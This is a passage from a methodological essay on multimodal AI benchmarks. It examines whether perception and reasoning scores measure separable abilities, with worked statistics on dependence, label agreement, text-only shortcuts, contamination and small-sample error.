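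Gao and colleagues found that the gains from training the encoder didn't carry over to tasks with other visual styles, and they take this as a sign that the architecture has to change. The gains may also have failed to carry over because the encoder was trained on only a few kinds of picture. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) comes closer to the kind of test needed here, with synthetic tasks that isolate visual reasoning from reasoning in language.

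Others defend a modular design, in which separate components handle perception and reasoning. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained *LATTE*, a family of models that hand perception to specialist vision models and reason over their outputs. These models scored 4% to 5% higher than comparable models across six benchmarks. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the 273,000 worked examples used in training. Still, the result shows that models can hand over perception and perform well on a range of tasks.

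A model with tools can also look at an image again. When o3 crops or rotates a picture, its reasoning determines what it sees next, which is much of what Gao and colleagues want. They reply that the tools return separate outputs to a model that still thinks in text, and compare this to giving a blind poet a better pen. The comparison seems too harsh for a model that can request and receive a closer view, although it may be fair for tasks that need continuous tracking.

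The two sides disagree less than the position paper's title suggests. Gao and colleagues accept that reasoning in text works well for captions and for questions about what a picture means. Words can also capture the ACRE task, since a weak model solved most of it with the help of written descriptions. It makes sense to ask whether perception or reasoning failed on such items, but it may not make sense for an item about a tangled path. A benchmark that mixes both kinds of item therefore can't give one meaningful figure for the share of perceptual failures.

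### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for separate abilities in a model's parameters. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged multimodal models with language models that were good at reasoning, combining their parameters without further training. The merged models reasoned better.

Before merging, perception depended mostly on the network's early layers, and reasoning on the middle and late ones. Merging improved reasoning, and every layer then contributed to it, while the distribution of perception across layers stayed largely the same. This is some of the better evidence that the two abilities are separable. It doesn't support a neat division into perception layers and reasoning layers, however, since the early layers contributed to both after merging.

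*FRISM* (2026) describes a trade-off between vision and reasoning when researchers merge the two kinds of model. Earlier methods tried to manage it by treating shallow and deep layers differently, or by merging only selected layers. A trade-off would fit the results in *DatBench*, where "thinking" models did better than their standard counterparts at mathematics but worse at reading text in images. However, *FRISM* uses MMStar as a test of reasoning, and two of MMStar's six core capabilities are coarse and fine-grained perception, so a change in that score could come from perception or reasoning.

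Some developers now train perception and reasoning one after the other. In *Perception Before Reasoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, first on visual understanding and then on reasoning. The resulting model did well on seven benchmarks, which makes the method useful but doesn't show that the two stages trained different abilities. Showing that would require perception scores to rise mainly after the first stage and reasoning scores mainly after the second, on tests that don't depend heavily on both abilities.

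Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare parts of a model. Training only the image encoder worked about as well as training it together with the language model. They take this as further evidence that improvements in language can't recover lost visual information. But their training data consisted of questions about book covers, which mostly require reading. Puzzles with clear pictures and difficult logic might produce the opposite result, with most of the gain coming from the language model. Together, the two results would be much closer to a double dissociation than either is alone.

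## Do the higher categories depend on the lower ones?

The higher categories seem to depend only loosely on the lower ones. Many benchmark designers claim that a model has to recognise what is in an image before it can understand the image, and understand the image before it can reason about it. Yet models that get a low-level question wrong often get a high-level question about the same image right, too often for lucky guessing to explain. These successes are hard to interpret, because the low-level question may ask about something that the high-level question doesn't require.

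### What stages predict

Suppose a model needs a certain fact from an image to answer a high-level question. If it gets the fact wrong, it can still guess, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time. So if L is the share of images on which the model gets the fact right, and g is the chance of a lucky guess, its expected accuracy H on the high-level question has a ceiling:

H ≤ L + g(1 − L).

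Paired questions allow a sharper test. On the images where the model missed the fact, its high-level accuracy should be about g.

Here are invented results for 200 images, each with one low-level and one high-level question. The other two columns show what to expect at the same overall scores, one if the two answers were unrelated and the other if the high-level answer strictly required the low-level one.

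| | Observed | Unrelated | Strict dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | 107 | 124 |
| Only low-level right | 50 | 53 | 36 |
| Only high-level right | 24 | 27 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 13 | 30 |
| High-level accuracy after a low-level success | 69% | 67% | 78% |
| High-level accuracy after a low-level failure | 60% | 68% | 25% |

The model correctly answered 24 of the 40 high-level questions that followed a low-level failure. If it had needed the low-level answers, it would have had to guess, and would have got about 10 right. The chance of guessing 24 or more correctly is about three in a million. This refutes the claim that these high-level questions require the answers to these low-level ones.

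It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the high-level questions require some perception. If the low-level question asks how many bands an armadillo has, a model can miscount them and still see that the animal has armour. The model may also have seen the right thing but picked the wrong option on the low-level question, or worked out the high-level answer from the wording of the options.

The results also don't show that the two abilities are unrelated. With only 40 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −8 to 26 points. Guessing on the low-level question also narrows the gap, because lucky guesses count as low-level successes. If all 40 failures were unlucky guesses, the model probably guessed right on another 13 images.

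Even a large gap wouldn't prove dependence, since a blurry or crowded image can make both the low-level and high-level questions hard. Stronger evidence comes from changing the low-level answer and seeing whether the high-level one changes too. ConvBench did this by replacing models' first answers with correct ones.

### Why a falling average is weak evidence

In all three columns of the table, average accuracy falls from 80% on the low-level questions to 67% on the high-level ones, whether the answers are unrelated or strictly dependent. The fall therefore shows only that the high-level questions are harder, although designers often present such a fall as support for their stages.

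*Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes people as recognising objects and their positions, then inferring properties such as material and function, and then using those properties to reach a goal. Its benchmark, PercepTax, has 28,033 template questions about 5,802 real and computer-generated images. An object description question might ask which object people use for writing with chalk, an attribute matching question which object is made of slate, and a taxonomy reasoning question which object could serve as a temporary stepstool.

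| | Object description | Attribute matching | Taxonomy reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, real images | 92% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5, real images | 89% | 78% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simulated images | 60% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5, simulated images | 52% | 42% | 46% |

On the real images, accuracy fell steadily from the lower categories to the higher ones. On the simulated images, both models did slightly better at taxonomy reasoning than at attribute matching, although reasoning is supposed to build on attributes. Neither pattern shows whether the higher categories depend on the lower ones, because averages don't show whether a model that picked the right stepstool also knew it was rigid.

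Lee and colleagues also gave models a worked example that went from the layout of a scene to its objects and then to their properties. GPT-5's taxonomy reasoning on real images rose from 59% to 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 14% to 34% on 50 harder questions written by experts. The team takes these gains as support for the hierarchy. They may be, but a worked example may also help just by prompting the model to consider more properties before it answers. Testing an equally detailed example in a different order would help separate the two explanations.

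### Same images, but correlations across models

*LENS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a proper test by using the same 3,400 photographs for questions on eight tasks. The perception tasks are counting objects, detecting them and deciding whether a described object is present. The understanding tasks are identifying relations between objects, locating a described object and reading text. The reasoning tasks cover spatial relationships and "scene knowledge inference", which requires outside knowledge or common sense. This design lets researchers check whether a model that miscounts the people in a station also draws the wrong conclusion about the station.

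The published analysis instead correlates the models' overall task scores. Scores for counting correlated at 0.73 with scores for identifying relations, and scores for judging whether an object exists correlated at 0.67 with scores for reading text. Yao and colleagues conclude that perception contributes directly to understanding, which in turn supports reasoning. But differences in the models' general ability could produce these correlations even if no task depended on another.

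The link between the lowest and highest tiers is also weaker than that conclusion suggests. Across the 16 models in their main results, counting and scene knowledge inference correlate at about 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.76. QvQ-Max, a reasoning model from Alibaba, counted correctly 50% of the time, the fourth-lowest score, but came second on scene inference with 59%. InternVL3-38B had the highest counting score, 63%, and scored 52% on scene inference. The team suggests that explicit reasoning can partly make up for weak perception, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each stage strictly depends on the one before it.

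The tiers don't form a consistent order of difficulty either. GPT-4o scored 54% on counting and 55% on scene inference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26% on locating described objects, an understanding task, and 59% on scene inference. But an object counts as located only if the model's box closely overlaps the correct one, so the gap may reflect this strict scoring more than ability.

### Cognition after perfect perception

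In *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that cognition does not depend causally on perception. They chose 350 Reddit posts with both an image and text, and wrote six questions about each.

The three perception questions run from attributes such as colour, through objects and written text, to a description of the whole scene. The three cognition questions run from simple matching of text and image, through emotion, sarcasm and humour, to causes, intentions and social relations. These are the averages for ten models:

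| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 85.3% | 82.9% | 69.0% |
| Cognition, all posts | 82.3% | 69.9% | 61.2% |
| Cognition, posts with perfect perception | 82.3% | 71.2% | 60.8% |

Getting every perception question about a post right made almost no difference to models' performance on the cognition questions, and they still failed 28.6% of them. The team considers this evidence that cognition is independent of perception. But the 28.6% shows only that perception is not sufficient for cognition. A theory of stages requires only that perception be necessary, so the important cases are those where perception failed.

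The table compares posts with perfect perception to all posts, rather than to posts without it, which makes any difference look smaller. If s is the share of posts with perfect perception, the gap between posts with and without it is the reported difference divided by 1 − s. Models passed the scene description only 69% of the time, so s is presumably no higher than 0.69. The gap at the middle level is then at most about 1.3 / 0.31, or 4 percentage points, and there is hardly any gap at the other two levels. This calculation is rough because it averages over ten models, but it supports the team's rejection of strict dependence better than their own comparison does.

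The small gap may mean that the perception questions covered details irrelevant to the cognition questions. For example, a model can recognise sarcasm from a post's text without knowing the colour of someone's shirt. In an additional experiment, most models did better on cognition when they first answered the perception questions in the same conversation, with gains of up to 15% at the highest level. This result also fits poorly with cognition being fully independent of perception.

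Li, Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.81 between the models' average perception and cognition scores. The correlation drops to about 0.15 without one weak model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, so it is poor evidence that cognition depends on perception or that both reflect a shared general ability.

### Chains of linked questions

*VCU-Bridge* (2025) links its questions more closely. Its benchmark has 1,050 chains, each with three questions about one image and four answer options per question. The first question is about a visible fact, the second is about a "semantic bridge" that explains how the visible evidence supports an interpretation, and the third is about the interpretation itself, which the paper calls connotation.

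In one comic, a yellow horse turns itself into a giraffe because a blue horse likes tall partners. The perception question is how the characters communicate, and the answer is speech bubbles. The bridge question is why the yellow horse wants to be taller. The last question is what the transformation symbolises, and the answer is the absurdity of changing oneself to meet other people's arbitrary standards.

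The paper gives accuracy at each level and for complete chains, so we can put limits on how well models did after a mistake. On the 400 chains about implied meaning, GPT-4o got 251 connotation questions right but only 213 complete chains, so it got 38 connotation questions right despite a lower-level error. It made 18 perception errors and 59 bridge errors, so at most 77 chains contained a lower-level error. Its connotation accuracy on those chains was therefore at least 38/77, or 49%, about twice what guessing would give. In the other two groups of chains, on aesthetics and emotion, this accuracy was at least 56%.

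These totals don't show how much a lower-level error affected the score. If the perception and bridge errors occurred in different chains, GPT-4o scored 49% after an error and 66% without one. If every perception error occurred in a chain that also had a bridge error, it scored 64% after an error and 62% without one. The dependence is therefore not strict, and it could be anywhere from moderate to nonexistent.

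Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, is a possible exception. On the same 400 chains, it scored only 20% to 24% after a lower-level error, as strict dependence predicts. But on the aesthetic chains it scored 12% to 14%, well below chance. The model may often have failed to give a clear letter, and the automatic grader counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong. That would make its errors at different levels occur together even if none of them caused another.

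### Does supplying the earlier answers help?

In a second experiment, models saw their own earlier predictions before answering the next question. GPT-4o's connotation accuracy rose by 16.6 points on average across the three groups of chains. *VCU-Bridge* treats such gains as evidence that connotation is causally linked to lower-level information. The gains are better evidence than falling average accuracy because the experiment changes the model's input.

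The lower-level material may also have contained hints about the higher-level answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chains from the top down. It started with the connotation question and its answer, then wrote a bridge question to support that answer and a perception question to support the bridge. Human annotators checked the chains. In the horse comic, the correct bridge answer mentions the blue horse's "stated dating preference for tall individuals", which points strongly to the option about other people's standards.

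The results for Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, suggest that the earlier questions and answers help by giving hints. On the aesthetic chains, the model got about a third of the perception and bridge questions wrong, but seeing its own answers raised its connotation accuracy from 68% to 83%. With those answers in context, it got the connotation question right on at least 73% of the chains where it had made a lower-level error. If the context helped mainly by supplying correct facts, these errors should have reduced accuracy more. Giving models deliberately wrong answers, or the earlier questions without answers, would show how much the facts matter.

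The team also trained models on similar chains. If connotation depends on perception, training on the lower levels should help with the higher one. Qwen3-VL-4B reached 60.75% on connotation after training on 10,000 questions spread over all three levels, and 59.5% after training on 10,000 connotation questions alone. The difference is five questions out of 400, far too small to show that training on the lower levels helped. Training on connotation alone also raised perception accuracy from 86.75% to 89.25%, so any benefit between levels may go both ways.

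After similar training, LLaVA-1.6-7B's perception accuracy on the aesthetic chains fell from 79% to 76%, while its connotation accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The model didn't have to get better at perception to improve at connotation, although it may already have had most of the perception it needed.

### When reasoning looks easier than recognition

*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang et al., 2026) reports cases where the usual order of difficulty seems to reverse. Its benchmark has 13,148 items about handwritten Chinese characters, emojis, mathematical figures, physics diagrams and chemical structures. In most of these domains, one missing stroke or bond can change the meaning of the whole image. The items cover three levels: recognition, combining symbols and reasoning about them, and critical thinking, which includes correcting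 errors.

Many models scored as high or higher on the second level as on the first. Five people who answered a sample of 1,000 items did worse as the level rose. The team calls the models' pattern a "recognition-reasoning inversion" and attributes it to linguistic probability, meaning that models fail to read the symbols but give the answer that usually goes with such a question.

Models most clearly do better in the higher categories than in the lower ones in mathematics and chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46% on identifying elements in molecular diagrams and 27% on identifying bonds, but 87% on predicting the products of reactions. In physics, GPT-4o scored roughly 15% on both recognition and reasoning. With emojis, its results declined in the expected order. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers, fell from 55.8 on English words to 35.2 on English idioms, and its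 accuracy on Chinese idioms was only 3% to 5%.

A large enough inversion would break the ceiling H ≤ L + g(1 − L) and refute strict dependence, but only if both questions concerned the same fact in the same image, and the levels here use different items. GPT-4o scored 26% on identifying special lines and angles in geometric figures and 78% on judging whether a graph meets the definition of a function. Failing to spot an angle in a triangle doesn't affect that judgement. The second task also seems to be a yes-or-no question, which would make it easier to guess.

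The explanation from linguistic probability is most convincing for handwriting. When asked to find malformed characters, most models had F1 scores below 2 out of 100, and some silently replaced a malformed character with the nearest real one. Similarly, a reader who misses typos may still fully understand the sentence, so the recognition task requires more exact perception than ordinary reading does.

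Chemistry has the same difficulty. Skeletal formulas leave out most carbon and hydrogen atoms, so the reader has to infer them from the corners of the drawing and the rules of bonding. One model identified a benzene ring and a nitro group but counted six hydrogen atoms instead of five. The benchmark classifies this as a recognition failure, although the model recognised both parts and made its mistake in applying a chemical rule. Recognising the parts might well be enough to predict how the molecule reacts.

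In some mathematics items, the model did not need to guess from linguistic probability because the question or image gave the missing fact in text. One geometry question stated that AB = AC, so the model could infer that two angles were equal without measuring the figure. In another item, the model read the printed formula y = log₂(x) from the image and used it to find where the function equals zero. Li, Kuang and colleagues correctly describe this as bypassing the curve, but reading a formula from an image is also perception.

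The human results show that the recognition questions are not hard for everyone. They don't show that these questions are easy for models, or that they test the perception required for the reasoning questions. Linguistic probability likely explains many of the handwriting errors, but the evidence that it causes the inversion in mathematics and chemistry is weak.

A better test would remove the printed formula and move the logarithm curve one unit to the right, so that it crosses the horizontal axis at 2. A model that reads the graph should answer 2, while one that relies on facts about logarithms learned in training would probably answer 1.

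## What else can a category score reflect?

A category score can reflect how designers collected, labelled and worded the items, as well as the ability the category is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmark papers often neglect these influences. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 papers from leading conferences that each introduced a benchmark for language models. The review allowed benchmarks with images but excluded those that required audio or video.

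| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Used a contested definition, among those that gave one | 48% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the intended ability | 53% |

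These percentages are approximate because the reviewers didn't always agree. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Most problems with a category score fall under Messick's two threats to validity, a test that is too narrow or too broad.

### Missing parts of the ability

Items that are easy to obtain may not be representative of their category. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's AIME score doesn't show how well it handles large numbers. An analogy category made from a puzzle website would have a similar problem, because the site's editors presumably chose puzzles that people enjoy solving.

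In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks with what people ask for. They used a language model to label the capabilities required in 42,617 conversations from 2024 in which Microsoft Copilot users uploaded an image. They then labelled 866 tasks from published multimodal benchmarks the same way.

| Capabilities required together | Share of conversations | Share of benchmark tasks |
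|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Knowledge and writing text | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| Recognition and writing code | 3.9% | 0.3% |

Benchmark tasks mostly require a label, a number or a short explanation, while users often want a finished report or a working web page. Ye and colleagues matched only two benchmark tasks to the combination of code and reasoning. One of them, MME's code subtask, consists of yes-or-no questions about code in a picture. A high score on it is weak evidence that a model can turn a sketch of a web page into a working page.

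Copilot had only recently started accepting images when the team collected the data, so people may use it differently now. A category meant for studying analogy also doesn't have to match what users want. The mismatch matters when a company uses the score to predict how useful a model will be.

The remedy is to define the range of tasks first and then sample from it. Designers of an analogy category could list the relations they care about (such as shared function, cause and historical origin) and the types of picture (such as photographs and diagrams). They could then write the same number of items for each combination of relation and picture type.

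### Unreliable labels

The remaining threats are factors other than the ability that can affect the score. These include answer formats and LLM judges, as the correlations between benchmarks showed. Category labels can also affect the score, and MM-OPERA, for example, reports no agreement figures for its labels.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

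κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two annotators each label 100 items as "analogy" or "other":

| | Annotator B: analogy | Annotator B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: analogy | 10 | 10 |
| Annotator A: other | 10 | 70 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 items. Each uses "analogy" for 20 items and "other" for the remaining 80. By chance, they would both choose "analogy" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both choose "other" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

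The annotators agree on 80% of the items, but neither called 70 of those 80 items an analogy. B labeled only half of A's analogy items as analogies. If a model solves 8 of the 10 items that both chose, 8 of the 10 that only A chose and 4 of the 10 that only B chose, its analogy score is 80% with A's labels and 60% with B's.

Ye and colleagues checked their labels. Two people each gave each of 200 conversations up to two of ten labels, and they shared at least one label on 96% of the conversations. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each picked two labels at random would share at least one 38% of the time. A stricter measure of overlap was 0.78, where 1 means identical labels, which is fairly good agreement for such broad categories.

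Using a language model to find the categories doesn't remove the problem. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a starting list of six categories adapted from MM-Vet and had it revise the list as it read batches of conversations. They ran this nine times, using conversations from Copilot or ChatGPT and a limit of 10 or 20 categories. Two researchers then merged similar names by hand. They report that every setting converged on the same ten categories, but only one of the nine runs produced all ten.

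| Category after merging | On the starting list? | Runs that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, knowledge, spatial awareness, language generation | Yes | 9 of 9 each |
| Reasoning, reading text | Yes | 8 of 9 each |
| Image editing and generation | No | 9 of 9 |
| Data analysis | No | 6 of 9 |
| Code generation | No | 5 of 9 |
| Document processing | No | 2 of 9 |

Much of the taxonomy's stability probably comes from the starting list. None of the ChatGPT runs produced a category for code, and one had no category for reasoning. Repeating the process from an empty list, or a very different one, would show how much of the taxonomy comes from the conversations.

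Designers can deal with unreliable labels with fairly little effort by having two people independently label a sample of items and publishing kappa for each category. A low kappa could mean that the category's definition needs rewriting or that two categories should be merged.

### Answering without the picture

If a model can answer a perception item without seeing the picture, the item doesn't test perception. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* showed in 2024 that this was common by giving eight language models the questions without the pictures. For 57% of the items in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46% of those in AI2D, at least six of the eight models answered correctly. Some questions contained the answer, such as one that asked for the shape of a "round dirt circle".

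The paper also suggests that some models had seen test items in training. The multimodal model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without the pictures and 44.8% with them, while the language model inside it scored only 25.7%. Leaked items could explain the gap between 25.7% and 43.6%, but the language model reached 35.1% when given two solved examples. About half of the gap may therefore come from the language model's trouble with the answer format.

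Newer models also do well without pictures. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks without telling them that the images were missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, and often described images they had never received. In *VMMU* (2025), commercial models averaged 51% on Vietnamese exam questions without the visual evidence, compared with 26% expected from guessing.

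The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 45%, which is still high for a test of visual understanding.

Prompt wording also affects scores. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Many designers use that instruction to find items that don't need the image, so they probably miss some.

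*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can answer without using the visual input. It may get the answer from its general training, or it may have learned which answers are common in a particular kind of test. Some questions in CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and bookcases in none of 42.

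To measure the second kind of shortcut, they trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until they had used each fifth for testing.

| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

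MMMU has few patterns of this kind, but GPT-4o answered 52% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from general knowledge. The two shortcuts may therefore affect different categories. General knowledge could raise scores on science or culture items, which many schemes classify as conception. Guessing common answers could raise scores for counting and spatial relations, which are often classified as perception.

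The patterns also help real models. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video, an open model, on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who saw only the first number would have concluded that the model had become much better at spatial perception.

Removing questions that models can answer without the image can distort a category. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. This filter is too strict, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing.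 A score below chance makes sense here, since the remaining questions are ones the model guessed wrong from the text.

They also report that model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes were between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended up one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, so chance could easily explain the changes.

Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench by filtering out those with overly predictable answers. LLaVA-Video's score without video then fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%. But the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the new score for that category reflects a different mix of questions. Brown and colleagues sensibly released the filtered set as a separate test.

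Automatic methods are accurate enough to flag items for a designer to review, but not yet to decide which individual items to delete. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people answer 3,000 items from either the picture or the text alone, to find out which items required both. Their best automatic method matched the human result on 61% of items, compared with 25% for random choice. The people didn't always agree with each other either, with kappas of 0.56 for pictures alone and 0.63 for text alone.

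Test writers can avoid most of the problem. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked open questions about images and videos, such as why someone stopped running after a bus. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion on a list. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on this test. Without the images and videos, it scored only 6.6% overall and below 10% in each of the four categories.

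If benchmarks published the score models get without the pictures next to the normal score for every category, readers could see which categories have this problem. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, adds a useful second control by keeping the picture and answer options but removing the question.

### Unequal difficulty

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues discuss an item in which a model must choose which object in a picture has a green blanket on its back. The options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building, so the answer is almost certainly the horse. If the wrong options were a donkey, a mule and a cow, the item would be much harder, even though the picture and the fact being tested would be the same.

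Differences in how plausible the wrong options are can look like differences in ability. Suppose a model knows the answer to half the four-option items in each of two categories and guesses on the rest. In the first category, it can always rule out two implausible options, so it scores 50% + 25% = 75%. In the second, all the options are plausible, so it scores 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%. The model looks weaker in the second category, but the gap comes entirely from the wrong options.

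Human scores can help show whether a category's items are harder. Guo and colleagues had 20 people answer their questions. They also found that social understanding was the weakest category for 21 of 25 models.

| | Physical and spatial | Social | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.8% | 36.4% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.5% | 40.0% | 48.4% |

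People also did worse on the social items than on the physical ones, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the social items could reflect harder or more ambiguous questions. That explanation fits the gap between the social and abstract items less well, because people did equally well on both, while GPT-6 Astra scored 9.5 points lower on the social ones. This is reasonable evidence of a real weakness, although items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

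Comparing models also accounts for item difficulty, because they all answer the same items. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 8 points on the physical items but trailed it by almost 4 on the social ones. The difficulty of the social items doesn't explain that reversal, though chance might. But such comparisons can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every model were bad at analogy, each one's analogy score would look normal next to the others.

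Designers could also use one group of models to estimate how hard each item is, choose perception and conception items of similar difficulty, and then test other models on them. This makes the categories fairer for comparing models, but it has the same drawback of hiding any real difference in how good models are at the two abilities.

### Small samples

Even with perfect items, a score from a small sample is imprecise. For a category with n items and a score of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

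1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin for the gap between two categories of the same size is about 1.4 times larger, because both scores are uncertain. These are the margins when the scores are around 60%:

| Items per category | Margin for one score | Margin for the gap between two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 43 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 125 | 9 points | 12 points |
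| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |

MLLM-Bench has ten questions per capability, which is too few to measure any single capability with useful precision. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests current models on tasks that should be easy, has only 18 task families in its reasoning and language category and 51 in its vision category. It reports a 95% interval next to each category score, which more benchmarks should do.

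The formula fails for very small categories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) mentions a mathematics benchmark with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. If a model solved three problems out of three, the formula would give a margin of zero, as if the model were certain to solve all such problems. Wilson's method, a standard alternative, gives a much more believable range of 44% to 100%.

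Comparing many categories at once makes chance differences more likely. If a model's true ability were 60% in all thirteen of a benchmark's categories, with 40 items in each, its highest and lowest scores would differ by about 26 points on average. About four of the 78 pairs of categories would differ by more than the 21-point margin. The model's best and worst categories would look like a clear strength and a clear weakness.

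Holm's method corrects for this. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Holm's method sorts the 78 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one fails. With 40 items per category, the largest gap would have to be about 37 points to pass. For a 10-point gap to pass, each category would need about 560 items.

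*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) uses this correction for 30 comparisons between pictures and written descriptions. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, succeeded on 225 items only with the picture and on 165 only with the description. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.003. The correction raises it to 0.028, which is still significant.

Guo and colleagues report a drop in one score that could easily be noise, which shows why corrections are necessary. When they raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort by one level, its score for working out past events fell by 14 points, and they take this as a sign that deliberation isn't what drives performance on their test. But their subcategories average only 47 items, so 14 points is about seven items. It was also the largest fall among the 66 changes they show, and the same score had risen by 16 points at the previous step.

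### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items in a model's training data, can distort a category profile because some categories are more exposed than others. If a designer takes the chart items from an old public dataset and writes the analogy items from scratch, a model may look better at charts than at analogies mainly because it was trained on those charts.

Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a benchmark's name raised models' accuracy when they answered without the images, which suggests that the models had learned something about those particular tests. Bean and colleagues point to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems written in the same style, probably because of contamination. The new problems could also have been slightly harder, so researchers need to check that the two sets are equally difficult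 for people.

Designers can keep some items in every category secret and compare scores on the public and secret items. Writing new questions about existing pictures also helps. Guo and colleagues did this, but they acknowledge that models may have seen some of their pictures and videos before.

### Knowledge and culture

MM-OPERA's item about the eagle and the lion requires a model to know where basketball and football began. A model that reasons well about analogies but doesn't know this will get the item wrong, which lowers its analogy score. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes the same problem for perception, where a model may see the picture correctly but still answer wrongly because it lacks background knowledge or the question is ambiguous.

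Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately. This can change which model looks better, as in these invented results for 100 analogy items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items where the model knows the facts | 60 | 90 |
| Solved among those | 45 (75%) | 54 (60%) |
| Solved among the rest | 4 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Analogy score | 49% | 55% |

Model B scores higher because it has the facts needed for more items, but Model A is better at finding the analogy when it has them. However, the 60 items for which A has the facts may also have easier analogies, so it would be fairer to compare the models only on items where both have the facts.

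Designers can also avoid questions that require specialist knowledge. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes VisualPuzzles as separating multimodal reasoning from domain knowledge, and Guo and colleagues rejected questions that required professional or academic training.

Everyday knowledge also varies between cultures. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if independent reviewers agreed on the answer, but they note that annotators with similar backgrounds may agree on something that people elsewhere would see differently. They therefore treat scores for reading people's emotions and intentions as a measure of agreement with their annotators. A model could lose points here for interpreting a polite smile the way people in another country would, even if it is no worse at understanding people.

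## How can category scores be made more informative?

Designers can make category scores more informative by recording how much of each ability an item demands, which step of an answer went wrong, and whether the model needed the picture. This takes more work than giving each item one label and averaging the marks. These records make a low score much easier to explain, though they don't prove that perception and conception are separate abilities.

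### Rating how much an item demands

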